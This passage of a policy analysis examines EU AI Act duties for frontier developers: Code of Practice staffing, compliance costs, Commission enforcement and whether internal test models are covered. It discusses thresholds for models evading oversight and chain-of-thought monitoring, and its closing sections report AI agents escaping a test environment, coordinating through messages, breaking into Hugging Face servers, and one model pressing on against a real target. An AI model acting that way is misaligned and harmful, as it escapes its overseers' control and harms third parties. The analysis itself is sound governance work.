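In April 2026 Google also moved misalignment out of the exploratory part of its framework. The framework now has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find out and use details of its own situation. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google will periodically assess the risk that it is misaligned, including when the company's own staff use it. If the risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The GovAI researcher's review calls this arguably the most important of the new thresholds, but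 says that its definition is vague and that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model has reached it.

The imbalance exists partly because success is hard to measure. A red team that gets past a filter has the dangerous answer as proof, and the company can repeat the attack after a repair. A test that finds no deception is harder to interpret. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection by many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Such a model may pass the test because it is honest or because it evaded detection.

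Testers can avoid part of this problem by telling a model to hide an ability and checking whether they can detect it. But this shows only whether the model can hide an ability, not whether it would do so on its own.

The Code may add slightly to the imbalance, because its examples of attacks on safeguards are jailbreaks and fine-tuning, which are both things people do to a model. It is harder to tell whether the Code has encouraged work on misalignment. Google's change in April 2026 fits the Code's requirements, but California's law also covers loss of control, and Google had included deceptive alignment in its framework before either set of duties applied.

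## What staff and management roles do the duties create?

Article 55 does not require a developer to appoint anyone, and recital 114 mentions internal accountability only as an example of good risk management. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among named levels of the company, from the board to the operational teams, to provide enough resources to the people responsible, and to promote a "healthy risk culture".

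### Who answers for the risks

Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities and describe an arrangement they presume is sufficient. In the table, "board" means whichever body supervises the executives.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed sufficient | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's whole risk process | A board committee or a suitable independent body | One board member |
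| Ownership | Managing the models' risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | An executive who has this task |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board assesses the process periodically |

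A signatory can choose another arrangement if it suits the company's structure. The presumption covers only this measure of the Code, so a company with all four roles in place can still breach the Act.

Banks use a similar scheme, in which business managers own the risks they take, a separate risk department checks the managers, and auditors check both. The separation matters most when a test result threatens a launch. At Norland, the head of product owns the biological risk and also wants to release the model on time. The chief risk officer has no product to launch and can judge more freely whether it matters that 28 percent of the attacks get past the filter. But Commitment 8 does not give the chief risk officer a veto. The company must describe in the Model Report how it decided to proceed, so the AI Office could at least ask whether this officer objected.

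The version for small firms does not repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and product development, so a start-up's head of research could check their own work. Few small firms can afford to train a model above the threshold, but a well-funded start-up might have only a hundred employees.

A signatory must provide resources "appropriate" to the risks, including staff, money, information and computing power. In the Code's examples of a good risk culture, staff can challenge decisions, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities. These are only examples, so a company that never runs such a survey does not break the Code.

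### The people who test the models

Appendix 3.4 requires a signatory's own evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. It gives three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
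- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

A good programmer with no background in biology could help with Norland's biological tests but could not reasonably run them alone. The four specified risks require different experts, such as virologists for biological weapons, penetration testers for cyberattacks and persuasion researchers for manipulation. Allowing equivalent experience matters most for loss of control, because few people have long careers in that field.

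A company's own testers are entitled to the same access, time and support as outside evaluators. If one team spent 20 business days, the Code's example, on each of the four specified risks in turn, it would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks, before a release. A developer that launches a leading model every few months therefore needs several teams working in parallel.

These requirements are close to what developers ask for anyway. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* lists a doctorate, equivalent practical experience or publications at leading conferences as preferred qualifications. These preferences are normal for a research laboratory, so they are not evidence that the Code has changed recruitment.

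### Work that continues after a release

The Code sets a timetable for much of the work. It does not list job titles, so the staff in the last column are inferred from the tasks.

| Task | Timing | Staff it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests during development | At each trigger point | Evaluators |
| Full risk process and Model Report | Before each release, and before changes that require an update | Evaluators, report writers, lawyers |
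| New report on the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Evaluators, report writers |
| Assessment of the Framework | At least every 12 months after a release | Risk managers, auditors |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident responders, lawyers |
| Review of who can reach the weights | At least every six months | Security engineers |
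| Keeping records | At least ten years for model documentation, five for incidents | Compliance staff |

The yearly assessment of the Framework resembles an audit. The company must judge whether its procedures will suit its models over the next 12 months. It must also record each failure to follow the Framework, explain why it happened, and plan how to prevent further failures. The people who ran the original tests are poorly suited to this work because they would be reporting their own lapses.

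Incident reporting requires staff who are available at short notice, because the shortest deadline is two days, including weekends. The Code does not require a desk staffed around the clock, which would take at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. Large developers already have staff on call for outages and break-ins, but they may not have a lawyer on call who can decide whether an incident is reportable.

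### What the job advertisements show

Anthropic's job advertisements are the clearest public description of these new posts. One, for a *Regulatory Programs Manager*, was online by 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out. The manager, based in Dublin, would handle the AI Act alongside privacy, copyright and online safety, and would write compliance documents and coordinate responses to audits and investigations.

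In August 2026, the month the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply, Anthropic was advertising for an *AI Compliance Officer*. The officer will build the compliance programme for the AI Act and similar laws, test the company's controls on a schedule, prepare for inspections and give the board regular reports. The officer will also run some "second-line" controls, the banking term for checks by people outside the business teams. But the officer reports to the head of Integrity and Compliance, and so is probably not the monitoring executive that the Code describes.

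Anthropic has also advertised for lawyers. Its *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation* would answer requests for information from the AI Office and other regulators, and work with a separate lawyer for frontier AI regulation. In another advertisement, Anthropic sought a lawyer to advise during safety and security incidents and work out what the company has to report.

OpenAI's recruitment is similar. Its undated, now closed advertisement for a *Senior Counsel, EU* gave the post an "immediate focus" on the legal work needed to implement the AI Act. OpenAI is also seeking a lawyer in San Francisco with at least ten years' experience, as *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*, to lead its compliance with the AI Act and with European and British rules for online platforms.

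The evidence from other developers is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* job includes turning outside standards into "launch and compliance practices" and defining criteria for auditors. Its *Product Counsel, AI Regulatory, DeepMind* post refers to "technical compliance teams", so Google already has engineers doing this kind of work. The available descriptions of these two jobs don't mention the AI Act. xAI, which now recruits as SpaceXAI, does mention the Act in *Sr. Security Engineer* (2026), but most of that post concerns security rules for its financial business, xMoney.

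Job titles can also mislead. Mistral AI's *Compliance Legal Counsel* vacancy is for a lawyer who deals with corruption, sanctions and export controls. A count of "compliance" jobs would include it, although it has nothing to do with testing models.

These advertisements are a small and uneven sample. They show which roles a few companies wanted to fill, but not whom they hired, and most of the jobs cover several laws. All those that name the AI Act are for lawyers, compliance managers or, at SpaceXAI, a security engineer who specialises in compliance. None is for a red-teamer or a safety researcher, though an advertisement for a red-teamer has no reason to cite a regulation. Developers may well have hired more of both since August 2025, but they would have needed them anyway as their models became more capable.

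Staff numbers are scarcer still. Mistral AI's *Product Regulatory Legal Counsel (EU)*, posted in spring 2026, lists a legal team of 24 people in Paris, Singapore and Palo Alto. The team handles contracts and intellectual property as well as regulation.

There is also little public evidence of who fills the senior roles in Commitment 8. A signatory must describe the division of responsibilities in its Framework, but it need not publish the full document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, may not provide the independent oversight that the Code mentions. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

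### What compliance costs

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on the draft of December 2024, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage roughly estimated that a large company would need no more than one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. He assumed that the company was already taking reasonable steps against major risks, and allowed that the number might be higher, though "certainly not several dozen".

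Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that three people are too few, even if only part of each job concerns the AI Act. CSET says the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices", which would take more than three people to reach. Both views could be right if companies start from different places. A developer that already runs thorough tests mainly has to document them, while one without such tests has to build the teams first.

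The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance. It assumed that each model would need five extra full-time staff for three months. Three would be operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year each, and two would be red-teamers or researchers at about €425,000 a year each. Together they would cost roughly €362,500 for the three months. The estimate also included an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and it assumed that larger models would take longer to test.

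For a model the size of GPT-4, the total is about €1.03 million, or 0.22 percent of an estimated investment of €457 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the systemic-risk threshold, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of €2 billion.

The percentages are too low because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. The same compliance work would cost roughly 1.5 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The estimate also predates the Code. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules of June 2023 and leaves out the security measures in Appendix 4, which could cost far more than the evaluators' salaries. The Future Society used the figures to argue for stricter rules, even though several of its assumptions, such as Californian salaries and a failed first evaluation, raise the estimated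 cost.

Its salary figure for legal and operations staff now looks about right for managers and low for senior lawyers. Anthropic offers €190,000 to €200,000 for the programmes manager, €200,000 to €255,000 for the compliance officer and €280,000 to €350,000 for the regulatory counsel. Together, the three posts cost €670,000 to €805,000 a year before overheads.

Compliance would not be expensive for a frontier developer even if The Future Society's estimate were far too low. At ten times the estimate, the cost would be 0.7 percent of the investment in the largest model. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be $80 billion a year if spread over ten years. A hundred compliance staff at €350,000 each would add about 0.05 percent to the yearly figure. A tenfold error would matter more to a smaller company just above the threshold,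 where the cost would be about 4 percent of a €234 million investment.

### Does the paperwork take time from safety research?

Skilled people are harder to find than money, and the EU AI Office (2026) is also competing to recruit those who understand these models. Brundage worried that inefficient reporting would occupy employees who should be working on "the substance of safety rather than its documentation", and give safety a bad name within companies.

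The advertisements partly ease the worry, since Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring lawyers and managers for the paperwork and not visibly moving researchers to it. But a lawyer cannot explain how the testers elicited a model's abilities or why a jailbreak failed. Anthropic's compliance officer will have to coordinate contributions that other teams write. Suppose each of Norland's ten evaluators spends three weeks on each of two Model Reports a year. That takes six of each evaluator's 46 or so working weeks, or 13 percent of the team's time, however many lawyers Norland employs.

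Some of that time is useful, because an evaluator who has to justify a test may notice that it was badly designed. Copying the same results into a second format helps nobody. Brundage proposed that companies should be able to rely on their public system cards and add only what was missing. The final Code partly allows this. A signatory can refer to information it has already given the AI Office, cover several closely related models in one report, and supply the report as a public link. A system card that is complete enough could therefore serve as much of the Model Report.

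The case that the duties help safety teams rests on Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4. A head of safety who wants more computing power, or four weeks for testing before a launch, can cite a commitment the company has signed. Having a monitoring executive also gives the team an ally in senior management. In a company where product teams usually win such arguments, this support could far outweigh the time spent on reports.

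That support was stronger in the draft Brundage reviewed, which contained numerical indicators. For the highest risk tiers, one indicator called for companies to spend 75 percent as many engineering hours on elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) as on their largest project unrelated to safety. If 200 engineers worked full-time on training the next model, 150 would have had to work on elicitation. Brundage called this unworkable and said that safety and other work should be blended in practice. Another indicator reserved 10 percent of research hours at larger companies for exploratory safety research. The chairs dropped all the indicators, so a head of safety can argue that the team's resources are not "appropriate" but has no minimum to cite.

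Outsiders cannot easily tell whether budgets and testing time have grown, because developers do not normally publish how their safety staff divide their hours. The AI Office is better placed to find out, because each Model Report must describe the access and other resources that the company gave its own evaluation teams. The Office can compare these from one release to the next.

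## Who enforces the duties, and with what powers?

Article 88 of the Act gives the European Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work on its behalf. A Polish or Spanish regulator therefore cannot fine OpenAI for inadequate red-teaming. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions national authorities because the announcement covers the whole Act, including the rules on AI systems.

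### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. They become more severe with each article, but the Commission can skip steps.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Nothing, though the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts | Either the information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk |
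| 93 | Request corrective measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Preliminary findings, and a chance for the provider to respond |

Suppose the AI Office reads about the jailbreak that researchers published four months after Norland's release. It could first request Norland's red-teaming records and its reasons for rating an attack as "very unlikely". If the answers left it unsure, it could attack the filters itself. If its testers then regularly got dangerous help from the model, it could demand stronger filters, or have Norland take the model off the EU market until they were ready.

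Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it does not mention Article 55. If Norland's tests were poor and the Commission had not evaluated the model, the Commission could fine Norland for breaching Article 55 but would have no express power to order better tests. A company facing a fine might well offer to improve its tests, and the Commission can make binding any commitments it offers to reduce a systemic risk.

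The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

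Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The actual fine would probably be much lower, because it must be proportionate to the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. For a start-up with little revenue, losing access to the European market is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

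### The year without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties but could refuse to answer the AI Office without risking a penalty. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes supervision in that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers talked to the Office regularly. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that others did not reply to the Office's informal questions about copyright.

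The EU also depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. When Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about hacking in spring 2026, the EU could not demand to test it. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent experts until its own powers began. But it appointed the panel only in June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

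It is unclear how far the Commission can punish breaches that occurred between August 2025 and August 2026. If a company failed to test a model properly in 2025 and still has not done so, the breach is continuing and the Commission can act. If the company fixed this before August 2026, it could argue that the penalty did not exist at the time. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models still qualify for this later deadline, and to prepare procedures for handling requests for information and model access.

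### How the Commission gets access to a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply.

To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can request access through a programming interface, the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The provider must ensure that no technical limits materially impede the evaluation, so it could not slow the model so much that thorough testing became impractical.

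The Commission can get far more access than outside evaluators normally do. Even METR did not get the internal data on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could demand that data, and OpenAI's lawyers would have no right to approve the Commission's conclusions.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This keeps the test questions from the developer, as does the Code's ban on storing outside evaluators' inputs without permission. But logs also help detect intruders, so someone who stole a tester's login might go unnoticed. The regulation allows the measure only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

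#### Choosing the experts

The Commission can recruit outside experts through an open call and keep a standing list of them, appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly, or use public procurement. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with any provider, including competitors of the one under evaluation.

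That condition affects many of the best-qualified testers. METR, for example, has signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, and other experienced testers work for developers under contract. The regulation does not exclude them automatically, because the Commission only has to take such contracts into account. Applying the condition strictly would leave the Commission with few experienced testers, but if it were applied loosely, a provider could attack the results as biased.

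#### What the provider can do in its defence

A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore be unable to check some of the evidence.

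The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Acting early could matter a great deal when developers can release a model worldwide in a day. But the Act does not appear to provide for interim measures against general-purpose models, so a provider could argue in court that only the legislators could create this power.

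### The Scientific Panel

The panel of independent experts advises the AI Office on matters such as how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risk. It has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia.

The scientific panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a simple majority of members to approve an alert, or at least 31 votes in a full panel. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

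The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. A member who leads one of the panel's tasks must make the request, with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it foresees a risk to confidential data.

Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. But some have other interests in the outcome. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They know unusually well what its vague phrases were meant to achieve, but they may be slower than others to conclude that a company tested too little despite following the Code. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, both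 of which test developers' models. Their experience is rare, but organisations like theirs depend on developers for some of their access.

The panel has mainly given advice so far. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. In November it began planning its work on evaluations and the main types of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes this work, does not mention any alert.

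### The first requests for information

Press reports give different dates and recipients for the first requests, largely because the Commission sent several sets of questions. Mätzler dates the first ones to Monday, 24 August 2026. This is consistent with a Euractiv interview published two days later, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Reports of requests in October mostly concern the separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

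The Commission's questions about safety went to fewer companies than its questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman's figure of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but Euractiv's account of the interview links that figure to the copyright questions. Virkkunen said in August that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. She told the panel on 9 October, again, that the recipients were providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Mätzler likewise reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

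Virkkunen did not name the companies in August or in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, so there is no public confirmation of which developers received the first safety questions. A company that received none may already have provided the answers.

In Dublin, Virkkunen listed three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission wants to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
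- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers keep track of the way people use a model after its release.

The questions about outside evaluators concern one of the weakest points in developers' public record, the short time they give testers. The three subjects don't include how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks, although answers about outside evaluators could reveal something about that. The AI Office may have started with matters it can check from documents, since judging resistance to jailbreaks would require it to run tests or decide how much robustness is enough.

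The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

### Is the AI Office big enough?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

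With 40 people, the unit could test roughly seven models a year if it spent a quarter of its time on evaluations, while tens of models are above the systemic-risk threshold. This estimate assumes that a team of four needs 80 business days to test a model for all four specified risks, using the Code's example of 20 days for each. With 230 working days in a year, ten such teams could test about 29 models if they did nothing else, but the unit also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare requests for information.

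*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also reports criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, who said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes.

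In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the EU needs to be able to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. This is a stronger argument than the one about staff numbers, because forty people can read every Model Report from 15 companies and still not learn that a red team missed the best attack.

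The Commission has replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that ENISA supports the department that houses the AI Office, including the department's cybersecurity unit. Virkkunen added that from August 2026 developers would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. The Office has since gained the panel's advice and a lead scientific adviser for testing, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower could save a small team a lot of time by identifying which test results to question.

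The Commission can also pay for outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety. The contracts were worth about €9 million in total and were divided mainly by type of risk. That would pay for useful tests, but it is small compared with the developers' own budgets.

The Commission does not appear to have published results from any Article 92 evaluation. In early December 2026, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop shows that the AI Office was also still asking experts how to carry out embedded evaluations, in which testers work inside the developer's organisation.

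The Office's powers can matter even if it evaluates only a few models a year. If it chose those models for the weaknesses in their Model Reports, every developer would have reason to expect that someone might repeat its tests. Until the Office completes its first evaluation, developers have little evidence of how thorough it will be.

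## Do the duties cover models that are still being tested?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the Act's duties for models depend on the model being placed on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The Commission's inquiry into the two companies therefore has to consider how far Article 55 applies to testing inside a developer's own laboratory, which is unsettled.

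### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure what several of its models could do. It ran the models with reduced safeguards and tried to keep the test environment off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out while looking for solutions to the test, compromising part of the company's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

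Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. The models also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

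Most of the activity came from an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model". A week later the company described it as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

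| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and begins repairs |
| 8 July | With the repairs finished, agents regain access to the internet |
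| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The people who dealt with the July outage never learned of the May observation. They repaired the damaged service and let the cybersecurity tests resume without understanding that agents had been cooperating and getting online for weeks. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several such signs.

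OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They would probably have helped, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. It later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The test also encouraged persistence. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and is training models to stop when a task is impossible.

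### Anthropic finds three incidents of its own

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Six of the runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, identified the three incidents by the second, and published its account on 30 July.

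Anthropic had told these three models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, so they did not have to break out. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

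Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, but it matters less to the victims. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The reading that leaves testing outside the Act

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) contains a broader exemption. As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI later described its model as a research prototype, which fits both provisions almost word for word.

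Another obstacle is that Article 55 binds only providers, who by definition place a model on the market. If nobody outside OpenAI could ever use the internal model, OpenAI was arguably never its provider. The think tank cep takes this view in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, noting that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal.

This reading seems to conflict with recital 114, which calls for testing before release, and with Article 55, which mentions risks from a model's development. Its supporters can reasonably reply that the duty to test before release falls on companies that go on to release the model, and that development matters because it can leave dangers in the finished product, such as a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the training data. A company that abandons a model would then never have had a duty under the Act to test it.

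If the Act does not regard a research prototype as a general-purpose model, the Code cannot make it one, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. This holds even though Samwald and colleagues say that providers should take measures along the entire lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" a model reaches the market, and require a Framework to take account of the models a signatory is developing or using.

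Laboratories train many experimental models and discard most of them, so requiring a full risk assessment for each would be expensive. A developer that faced legal duties as soon as it tested for dangerous abilities might also test less.

### The reading that brings internal models in

The exemption looks narrower in recital 97, which explains the definition and describes the exempt models as those used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that employees also use for ordinary work would not qualify. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

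Internal use may even count as placing a model on the market. The Commission makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. That exception would be pointless if internal use could not trigger the duties. Suppose Norland keeps a larger model in-house and its engineers use it to write and check the filters for the public chatbot. The chatbot would then depend on a model that never leaves the company.

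Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by Lawfare in September, that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. She thinks the question is especially important if AI systems begin to build their own successors, since much of that work would happen inside the laboratories. An exemption for everything internal would then cover the most capable models when outsiders know least about them.

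The Commission's guidelines offer some support for both answers. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and treat the provider's later development as part of the same model. But most of their examples of placing a model on the market involve parties outside the provider. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) lists offering the model through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service, and building it into a product. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* summarises placing on the market as making the model available to others in the EU.

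*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research before the incidents, examines four ways the Act could cover internal deployment. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, one of them starts from AI systems instead of models. A developer can put a system into service for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 links such systems to the models inside them. This approach doesn't require an outside customer, but it is weaker for a model that only staff in California use.

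The argument for regulating internal deployment may not cover a model that is still being tested. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a model remains exempt while researchers test it, until employees start to rely on it in their work. OpenAI's internal model was undergoing an evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it may have been exempt unless staff were also using it for other work.

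Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions" fits this case poorly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI did not intend a trial there.

Recital 115 is better support for the broad reading. It calls for providers to report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and for cybersecurity protection throughout the model's lifecycle where appropriate. But a recital cannot override an article, and a court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine that contradicted the plain words of Article 2(8).

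### How much depends on the internal model

On the text alone, the narrow reading is stronger for a research prototype that its developer only tests and never releases, while the broad reading is stronger for a model that employees use to run or build a commercial product. The Commission may not need to choose between them, because the incidents also involved models the companies sell.

DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards, but under the Code's definition that does not make it a separate, unreleased model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol caused only a small share of the damage, which weakens a case based on it.

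If the internal model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, the Commission could also cite its own guidelines to argue that the two are versions of a single model. OpenAI could answer that months of further training made the internal model materially different, and that the guidelines do not bind a court.

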